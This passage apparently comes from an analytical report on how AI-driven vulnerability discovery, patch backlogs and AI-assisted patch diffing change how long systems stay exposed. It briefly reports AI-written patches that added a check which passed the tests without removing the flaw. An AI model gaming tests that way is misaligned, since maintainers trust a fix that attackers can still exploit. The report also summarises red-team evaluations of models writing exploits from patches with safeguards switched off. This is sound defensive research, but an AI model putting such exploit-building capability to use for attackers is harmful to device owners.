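### Letting machines install the patches

The most effective way to shorten the queue is to install patches automatically. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) estimates that about 90% of KEV instances are on laptops and workstations, and recommends updating those automatically so that staff can concentrate on servers. The company counted more than 40 million automatic patch installations over a year and says customers reversed fewer than 0.1% of them.

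Qualys's 0.1% can't be compared directly with the 18% of patches that Beattie and colleagues found faulty, because Qualys counted installations and the older study counted patches. One bad patch can fail on thousands of machines or on only a few. Qualys's customers also probably automated their simplest machines first, and they may have put up with some faults without reversing the patch. Qualys sells the automation, so it has an interest in a low figure. Still, if the rate is 0.1%, a long wait before patching an ordinary laptop is hard to justify.

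Automatic updates help most when they are on by default, because few owners change the setting. Makers find it hard to add them to older devices. A router maker, for example, can include them in a new firmware version, but owners have to install that version by hand, and those who most need automatic updates are the least likely to do so. Automatic updates don't help phones and routers that are unsupported.

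Updates that need no restart shorten a different part of the delay. In the example of the company with monthly restarts, they would cut the total from 27 days to 12. In practice, Microsoft's hotpatching halved patching times at four large companies. Linux distributors also offer live patches for the kernel. But these methods work for only some kinds of change, and a program that has already loaded a flawed library usually still has to restart. Most routers and industrial controllers have no equivalent.

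### Protecting machines without a patch

An owner who cannot patch a machine can often keep attackers away from it, as the French shops did. A company can also put an old machine on a separate part of its network or allow connections to it only from a few known addresses.

BOD 26-04 encourages this. According to Inside Privacy, an agency that takes a machine off the internet can get a longer deadline. Qualys goes further, saying that isolating the machine or uninstalling the software counts as a full remedy. The Wiley Rein lawyers read the guidance more strictly and say CISA expects agencies to install the patch when there is one and to contact CISA if they have severe difficulty.

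A company cannot isolate a web server or the login page of a VPN gateway, but it can use a firewall rule that recognises and blocks an attack, like CrowdSec's rule for PHP2Shell. But a rule written in a hurry may miss a variant of the attack, and staff may come to treat the rule as a substitute for the patch.

### Patches that AI writes or tests

AI models can also write patches. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. Models have improved a lot since then. Writing patches faster means users wait less for a fix, but it also gives them more patches to install. In the queue example, arrivals rise while capacity stays at 110.

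AI could help owners more by taking over the testing. A model could run a company's programs before and after a patch, compare the results and explain any difference. In the 27-day example, this would save at most five days, because the other 22 are spent waiting for a scan, a meeting and a restart. It would save more if managers trusted the tests enough to drop the meeting too, and less at a factory with no spare controller to test on.

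AI agents could also install the patches. If they raised the team's capacity from 110 a week to 150, the backlog in the example would stop growing. But an agent with permission to install software on every server would be a valuable target for attackers, so companies would have to guard it at least as closely as an administrator's account.

None of this helps much with devices that their makers no longer support. A model might write a good patch for an unsupported router, but many devices accept only firmware digitally signed by the maker. Even if a router accepts other firmware, its owner would have to find and install the patch.

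## What happens when AI reports thousands of flaws at once

A maintainer can write a patch, with or without AI, only after hearing about the flaw. Maintainers have not yet heard about most of the flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software in 2026, and the company's own counts show where in the process those flaws are held up.

### The first 23,019 findings

By late May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its partners were searching their own products at the same time. Anthropic gave these figures for the open-source projects:

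| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 75 patches cover about 1.2% of the 6,202 candidates. The 530 reports included 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked for raw findings. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

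Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers still had time before the 90-day deadline. Some had probably released patches without advisories, which Anthropic could have missed. Maintainers also already had more reports than they could handle.

Later figures suggest that the deadline explains only part of the shortfall. The May count included 1,596 reports of all severities, according to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026). By early September, all of those reports were more than 90 days old. Anthropic knew of 421 patches by then, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Even if all of them fixed flaws from the first 1,596 reports, only 26% of those reports had led to a patch. Some of the unchecked reports were probably wrong, so the share of real flaws patched was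 somewhat higher.

### The dispute over the November figures

By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. A week later, VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, published a harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted only 217 fixes.

The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries. Besides the 217, the ledger listed 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, 193 that it had not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

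Garrity argues that fixes have stalled, because the ledger gained only 15 in two months. Anthropic's dashboard shows many more over the same period.

| | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, explains that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. The 217 are the ones also marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches and withholds most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, so the ledger is probably out of date. The 629 is therefore the better estimate of how many patches exist, but it is still small compared with the number of candidate flaws. In two months, maintainers released 208 patches, while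 Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new candidates.

About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, but that figure understates how fast maintainers work. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries over those two months, so many maintainers had received their reports only a few weeks earlier.

Neither count includes what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says business customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes that speed mainly to businesses fixing their own code, without going through a volunteer maintainer. Some of those flaws may also have been minor.

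VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, whereas the rate it gives for all flaws, about 1.4%, would predict about six. It doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. But most of them went through coordinated disclosure, and the low number may mean that this process worked. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck's review ends with an advertisement for its own products.

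### Checking takes longer than finding

In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The six security firms it pays had reviewed 6,376 candidate vulnerabilities by November 2. Even if they did all of it in the seven months after Glasswing began, they reviewed only about 900 a month. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take nearly three years, if no new ones arrived.

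Skipping the review could do harm, even though the firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could never reach the faulty code. The firms also review the flaws that look most serious first, so the remaining candidates may be weaker.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a much worse experience. Poireault writes that Anthropic sent them 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 of the first 34 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. They had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the reports they had decided on.

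These reports came through OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October. It sends the model's findings to maintainers who sign up, without human review. An earlier test had gone much better. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong.

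Part of the difference probably comes from who made the decision. An outside tester mainly checks whether the bug is real, while a maintainer also considers whether an attacker could exploit it given how people actually run the program. Many researchers have also searched curl for years, so it may have few serious flaws left to find. One project is not enough to estimate the scanner's error rate.

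Maintainers also often rate flaws as less severe than the model does. Among the findings that had both ratings in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers who want to fix the most dangerous flaws first therefore have to rate the findings again.

### Volunteer maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Many open-source projects depend on a few people who work on them in their spare time. Suppose a project receives 45 reports, each takes three hours to check, and its volunteers have a combined five hours a week. Checking all the reports would take them 27 weeks, not including the time needed to write patches.

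Anthropic says a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only closed cases, as many companies' mean times to fix do. When Anthropic published it, 455 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported were still open, so the average is a poor guide to how long a typical reported flaw stays open.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to projects that can keep up. That leaves out the projects with the least time, whose flaws are likely to stay open longest. According to Pogorelec, maintainers also have no fixed deadline for unreviewed findings, so a busy project can leave them unaddressed.

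Some projects cope well. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which has professional staff, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify the flaw immediately.

curl has chosen to give up some secrecy. Since October 26, its maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because of what they call an "avalanche" of reports. This saves them from running a private process for each one, but attackers can read about the flaw before there is a patch. That may be a reasonable choice for minor bugs. It becomes dangerous if the person reporting a flaw underestimates it.

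AI can write some of the patches, but maintainers still have to check them carefully. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. Few of their patches blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing something else. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, deliberately chose hard cases, and newer models probably do better. But a maintainer who accepts a faulty patch may close the report while attackers can still exploit the flaw.

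### Products that contain the fixed code

Some of the other flaws, like the one in wolfSSL, are in code that manufacturers build into their own products. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes two in dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses and assign addresses to devices. It also includes flaws in open62541, a library that lets industrial machines exchange data.

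If router makers took 1.34 years, the average delay in the AutoFirm survey, a patch that dnsmasq's developers published in May 2026 would reach router firmware in about September 2027. A router maker that wanted to act sooner may not know which of its products contain the faulty version.

Library patches can be deployed much faster when one organisation controls the whole product. A cloud company can install the new library on its own servers the same day, and browser makers can send it out through automatic updates. For most other products, the delays after the library is patched are likely to be much longer than the two weeks it may take to write the patch.

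If Anthropic got all 5,087 reported flaws patched next week, people with well-maintained software would be safer. Owners of devices that use old copies of the affected libraries could be in more danger, because attackers could study the patches to find the flaws.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

Anthropic's findings are a small part of a much larger increase. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to Greig's *Google* (2026), CISA had reported in September that experts expected 96,000 by the end of the year.

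Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new CVEs to AI-assisted searches. The 442 credited to Anthropic make up only about 0.5% of the total, so many other researchers and companies must be using AI tools too. The exact share found with AI is uncertain because CVE records have no standard label for such flaws.

Microsoft's monthly updates grew even faster. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites counts by Talos, a security research group at Cisco. Before June, Microsoft's updates covered about 100 flaws a month. The September update covered 975, including three that attackers had already exploited, and the October update covered 1,415, including one already exploited.

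Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into one update, so a company did not have to install 1,415 separate patches in October. Fixing more flaws in the same update adds little work for the people who install it. The increase is harder to manage when the flaws are in hundreds of separate products, each with its own update and tests.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines whether attacks have grown as fast as disclosures. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main figures:

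| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |

At the same rate, 141 in eight months would become about 212 in a year, an increase of two-thirds. Monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740. Talos similarly found that CVEs rose faster than additions to the KEV catalogue, by 105% compared with 37%. Attackers therefore have more flaws to use, but most of the new ones have not led to attacks so far. Some still may, since many became public only a few months ago.

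Google found that 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were exploited, while VulnCheck found 1.4%. The two organisations probably count different kinds of evidence as exploitation. VulnCheck says the share it counts as exploited has stayed about the same, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the number disclosed.

The flaws that AI finds also seem to be more serious than average. Half of the AI-found flaws that Google identified would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI tools at important software. Researchers may also be more likely to mention AI when the flaw is impressive. Even so, a company cannot assume that most of the additional reports are trivial.

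### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

How much safer this work makes software depends partly on how many flaws there are. If researchers remove 40 flaws from a program that has 50, attackers have much less to find, but removing 40 from a program that has 50,000 makes almost no difference.

Rescorla (2005) examined public records of flaws in four operating systems in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* If the supply of flaws were running out, researchers should have found fewer new ones in a given version each year, but Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it while many machines are unpatched. Rescorla argued that finding and publishing a flaw could do more harm than good if attackers would probably never have found it themselves.

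*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found better evidence that flaws do run out. The study covered 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years and traced each flaw to the version that introduced it, to separate flaws in the original code from those that developers added later. The rate at which people reported the original flaws fell slowly, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. OpenBSD's developers are known for checking their code unusually carefully, so other software may improve more slowly.

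AI could speed this up considerably. If a program's old flaws have a half-life of 2.6 years when people search for them, and AI searches ten times as fast, half of the flaws would be found in about three months and 93% within a year. Talos expects a similar pattern, with the number of new CVEs levelling off once AI has worked through the old code.

Better models could keep adding to the supply of known flaws by finding ones that earlier models missed. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The first search had left many flaws in Firefox, including some that the older model could have found. The number may rise again with each new generation of models.

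Developers also keep writing new code, and 38% of the flaws in the OpenBSD study were in code added after the study began. AI now helps people write much more software. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in 2026 in AI-related software alone. Developers can catch many such flaws by running a model over new code before they release it, and Anthropic expects this to make software much safer in the long run.

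Anthropic's totals show no sign so far of a shortage of candidate flaws. Its models added about 3,100 between late May and early September, and nearly 12,000 in the following two months. Anthropic may have scanned more projects or used stronger models in the autumn, and some candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms.

If AI found most of the remaining flaws, some users would gain more than others. Chrome's users could be safer within weeks, but a router whose maker no longer supports it would keep all its flaws. Rescorla's argument is strongest for unsupported devices like this, because publishing their flaws informs attackers without leading to a fix.

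### Whether withheld findings stay secret

Keeping a flaw secret until there is a patch protects users only if nobody else finds it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 exploits for flaws that a private group had kept secret. It estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year, and that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,000 reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. It estimated that at least two people independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

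Both estimates can be right. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if someone published the flaw, so they missed cases in which another attacker kept it secret. The flaws in their collection may also have been unusually hard to find. Chrome and Firefox attract many researchers who earn rewards for reporting bugs, so two of them are more likely to find the same one.

If 20,000 of Anthropic's unreported candidates are real and distinct flaws, others would find about 1,100 of them within a year at an annual rediscovery rate of 5.7%, and 4,000 at a rate of 20%. Most of these finders would be researchers who want the flaws fixed, but an attacker needs only one usable flaw in a product the target runs.

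These rates date from before many groups could run similar models on the same code. Suppose each of k groups has a chance q of finding a particular flaw within 90 days. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each group independently has a 2% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 10% for five groups, 40% for 25 and 87% for 100. In practice, groups with similar models tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so once one model has found a flaw, another is more likely than usual to find it too. If each group's chance is 30%, five groups are enough for an 83% chance that at least one finds the flaw.

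Overlaps between searches also roughly indicate how many flaws remain. If one group finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, a standard estimate puts the total at 100 × 80/40 = 200. The two groups have found 140 of them, so 60 remain. If both groups use similar models, the true number is probably higher, because they miss the same difficult flaws. But in general, the more often researchers find the same flaws, the sooner the flaws will run out and the less time each one will stay secret.

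Little direct evidence shows how common rediscovery has become. In June, Garrity described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. By September, Garrity had counted 18 flaws in the ledger that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 flaws then marked as fixed in the ledger, they made up about 9% of that group. The share could be higher for flaws that wait longer.

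VulnCheck also cites the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws, but this is probably a misreading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. If someone else had already reported a flaw, Anthropic would list the entry as withdrawn, though entries can be withdrawn for other reasons too.

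An attacker who found one of the withheld flaws would have a zero-day. Google's count of exploited zero-days rose by about three a month in 2026, which is too small an increase to suggest that attackers are finding hundreds of withheld flaws. But the count includes only attacks that someone noticed, and it ends in August, before Anthropic's models produced many of their current candidate flaws.

Someone could also steal or leak the findings. Before it reports a flaw, Anthropic publishes only a date and a digital fingerprint of the details, which an attacker cannot use to work out the flaw. But the details are stored on computers at Anthropic and the firms that check its findings, and later on the maintainers' computers. The PHP2Shell leak came only a day before the planned patches. A leak of thousands of flaws that nobody had begun to fix would do much more damage.

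The shorter disclosure deadlines that Anthropic will introduce in January 2027 cannot prevent this, because a deadline starts only when a maintainer receives a report. At the current pace of checking, some unreported candidates will wait for years.

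## How quickly a published fix is turned into an attack

A flaw stops being secret once the software's maintainer publishes a patch. Anyone can compare the code before and after the patch to work out what was wrong with the old version, which security researchers call patch diffing. For example, if the new code checks the length of a file name and the old code did not, the flaw probably involved names that were too long.

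### Why it used to take weeks

Finding the change that fixes a vulnerability is fairly easy when the source code is public. But Microsoft ships Windows updates as finished programs, so an analyst first has to reconstruct readable code from machine instructions and pick out the fix from many changes unrelated to security. The analyst then has to find an input that reaches the faulty code and crashes it. Few people can also turn the crash into control of the machine, which is usually the hardest step because modern systems have several layers of protection against it.

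Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* matched 11,079 public exploits to CVE numbers and found that they appeared an average of 37 days after the patch. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) listed nine flaws from 2018 and 2019 that attackers apparently began using within two days of someone publishing exploit code or a demonstration. Writing the exploit had probably been the main obstacle to attacking those flaws.

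The most famous attack on a patched flaw is WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of Windows computers in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. Its creators did not have to work out the flaw from the patch, because the US National Security Agency had written an exploit years earlier and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it four weeks before the attack. Xiao and colleagues cite WannaCry as an example of the time defenders used to have, but the 59 days are better evidence of how slowly owners patched than of how long an exploit took to write.

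Xiao and colleagues also write that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. They seem to have the figure backwards. The analysis, by Metrick and colleagues, covered 60 flaws, and attackers first used about 25 of them after the patch came out. Its percentages imply that attackers exploited about 16 of those 25 within a month, so waiting a month to patch was often too long even before AI could help attackers.

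### Anthropic's experiment

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, published a test of how much of this work language models can do alone. They used the 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine whose delays they had also measured, and 21 for the Windows kernel.

For each Firefox patch, a model received the code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the bug report. It first had to crash the old copy but not the new one, to show that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to write an exploit that read a secret from a file that code in a web page should not be able to reach.

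The Windows test was harder because the models had no source code. They worked from the compiled programs, an automated reconstruction of the source code, and Microsoft's short public notice. A model succeeded if it gained full control of the machine from an ordinary user account. Microsoft released the patches after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned someone else's exploit from that data.

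| | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws crashed, out of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 8 | 2 |
| Windows flaws crashed, out of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview used its first Firefox flaw to cause a crash in about 12 minutes. It had its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the release that fixed the first flaw. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

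Weaker models were much better at causing crashes than at writing exploits. Opus 4.8 caused crashes with almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited only a quarter as many in Firefox. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one Firefox flaw each. None of the weaker models completed a Windows exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close several times.

Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In 50 repeats of the crash test for each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. Reliability saves an attacker money but isn't essential, because one success in 50 attempts still produces a usable result.

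Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks. Mythos Preview caused crashes using 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Companies that use these ratings to decide which patches can wait are relying on estimates of what human experts would find worth the effort.

### What the test left out

These times are best cases, because each model had three attempts at each stage and the researchers added the time of its fastest crash to the time of its fastest exploit. They also tested Firefox's JavaScript engine outside the browser. In the full browser, web pages run inside a further sandbox, which an attacker would usually have to break out of before taking over the computer. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

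Anthropic switched off the safeguards that normally block requests for exploits, so an ordinary customer would have received less help from the same models. The experiment also did not cover finding vulnerable machines, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection, all of which an attacker has to do.

Some features of the test made it harder than a real attack. The researchers removed the maintainers' own test for each Firefox bug, which can show how to trigger the bug, and limited how much text a model could process in each attempt. A criminal group could spend more and have an expert help when the model got stuck.

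The UK government's AI Security Institute tested some of the missing steps on simulated networks, where a model has to find its own way from one machine to the next. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one network in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. The technology journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

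### Whether Mythos Preview was really a leap

Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and had been released without leading to a disaster. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

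Epoch AI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared tied because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

The review found much weaker evidence of a leap in the ability to find flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In an early scan of curl, which its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

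This doubt matters less for N-days than for zero-days. An attacker who starts from a patch already knows roughly where the flaw is and needs the model mainly to write the exploit, the task where the model's lead is clear. The lead was also temporary. If the earlier trend continued, a typical leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's April level by about November 2026.

### How the average time to exploit became negative

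The most quoted evidence on real attacks is Mandiant's "time to exploit", the average number of days between a patch and the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the figures up to 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figure for 2024, and Kutscher (2026) gives the estimate for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026*.

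| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The average can be negative because it includes zero-days. A flaw that attackers use 20 days before the patch comes out counts as −20.

This also means that the average can fall without attackers getting any faster. Suppose they use ten flaws in a year. Five are zero-days, which they attack an average of 20 days before the patch, and they attack the other five an average of 30 days after it. The overall average is (5 × 30 − 5 × 20)/10, or 5 days. The next year, the average for each group is the same, but seven of the ten flaws are zero-days. The overall average is now (3 × 30 − 7 × 20)/10, or −5 days.

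Zero-days became more common in Mandiant's data, rising from 58% of exploited flaws in 2018–19 to 70% in 2023. Among flaws first exploited after the patch, the share attacked within a week changed much less. It was about 28% in 2018–19, going by the percentages in Metrick and colleagues' analysis, and 29% in 2023, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. These shares are based on only 25 and 41 flaws, so a modest change could have been missed, but they don't suggest that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days to 5 for these flaws.

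The 2023 average also depends heavily on a few flaws. According to prog.world, Mandiant left out 15 of the 138 flaws as outliers, and including them would have raised the average to 47 days. That is higher than the 32 days for 2021–22, though Mandiant may have removed outliers from the earlier figure too.

Estimates of the time between a fix and the first attack tend to be too short for recent years, because the slower attacks have not happened yet. If a maintainer patched a flaw in December 2025 and attackers first used it in August 2026, an estimate published in spring 2026 could not have included that attack.

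Above all, the average covers only flaws that attackers used, because time to exploit can't be measured for a flaw that nobody attacks. The average of −7 days therefore does not mean that attackers typically strike a week before a patch. Of the 2023 flaws with a published exploit or demonstration, 72% had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

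### How little is known about when attacks began

Mandiant's dates are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that reports of a first attack often give only the month or quarter. A date known only to the quarter can be wrong by weeks, which is more than the entire 12-day fall from 5 days to −7.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, November 2026) tested how far public records can show how quickly attacks follow a fix. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. Only 15.7% had a dated record of a patch. For 2,401 of the flaws, the earliest attack date was just the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so attacks could have started days or years before. For 875, the date came from a direct observation, nearly always by a decoy machine.

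Bonhomme and Dulaunoy then excluded flaws that a catalogue had added in bulk and those whose two dates could not be put in order, which left 366. For 307 of these, the patch came before the first evidence of an attack, by a median of 188 days. For the other 59, the patch came after it, by a median of 7.6 days. They report the two groups separately because a combined average would not describe either one. Neither median is a good measure of attackers' speed, because most of the attack dates are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw.

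They also found that a mistake in the data can easily look like a trend. One of their sources had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and this error produced 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. After they corrected it, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months. About 30% of the 495 were more than a year old, so the 1.4% compares exploited flaws of all ages with newly published ones. It is therefore not the share of flaws that attackers ever use, though people often quote it that way.

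The ratio of exploited flaws to disclosed ones was 2.7% in late 2023, then fell because disclosures grew faster than attacks. In the first half of 2026, the number of CVEs rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%.

In November, KIberblick reported that VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4%. If that was a new calculation for the whole year, attackers started using roughly 900 more flaws between July and mid-November, nearly twice as many as in the first half. But it may be the earlier figure repeated, which would not show that the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with disclosures.

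A better measure is the share of one year's flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025, attackers had used only 1% of the flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. That share will grow, since many attacks start later. More than 10,000 of those flaws had public exploit code, but much of the AI-written code did not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a supposed exploit is that it contains no exploit code.

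The evidence on speed is mixed. VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication was about 200, close to VulnCheck's counts for 2024 and 2025. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows a sharper change a year earlier. The number of new high- or critical-severity flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

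According to Greig, Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws in 2026 mainly to attackers turning known flaws into exploits faster, rather than to more zero-days. In one case, a group of attackers was using a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it by day seven. The researchers consider it possible that attackers use AI to compare patched and unpatched versions, but they did not say how often this happens.

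### Why attacks may lag behind ability

In Anthropic's experiment, a model available in April 2026 could turn many patches into working exploits within hours, for a few thousand dollars. No public data yet show criminals doing this on a large scale. Mandiant's average had already turned negative in 2024, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches directly resulted from AI. Most successful break-ins still came from basic human and organisational failures.

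One likely reason for the gap is that most attackers had no access to Mythos Preview during the half-year that VulnCheck's figures cover. Anthropic released it on April 7 only to partners it had chosen. If lack of access was the main obstacle, attacks in the first days after a patch should rise as similar models spread. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warned in November that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks, though Google was also promoting its own AI defences.

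Attackers may also have little need for more exploits. Many devices still have old flaws for which exploits already exist, and a criminal group can only break into so many companies at once. If so, making exploits easier to develop would have more effect on which flaws attackers use than on how many.

Flaws that used to take too much work to exploit are the most likely to become more dangerous. In 2023, attackers began using a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin one day after someone published an exploit. They took almost three months to start using an equally severe flaw in Fortinet's network devices, although exploits for it were also public. Exploiting the Fortinet flaw required careful manipulation of the device's memory, which Mandiant's analysts thought made it less worthwhile to attack. Mythos Preview can do much of that kind of work for about $2,000, so owners of such devices can no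 longer count on having months to patch a flaw because it is hard to exploit.

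## Estimating how long systems stay exposed

The danger that faster exploits pose to a device depends on how long it stays unpatched. We can estimate how long servers, phones, routers and controllers are each open to attack by combining their patching figures with the time attackers need to build an exploit.

### Measuring exposure

For one flaw on one machine, Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses a simple formula:

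exposure = max(0, patching time − exploit delay)

If attackers need 10 days to write an exploit, an owner who patches after 40 days is exposed for 30 days, and an owner who patches after 5 days is not exposed.

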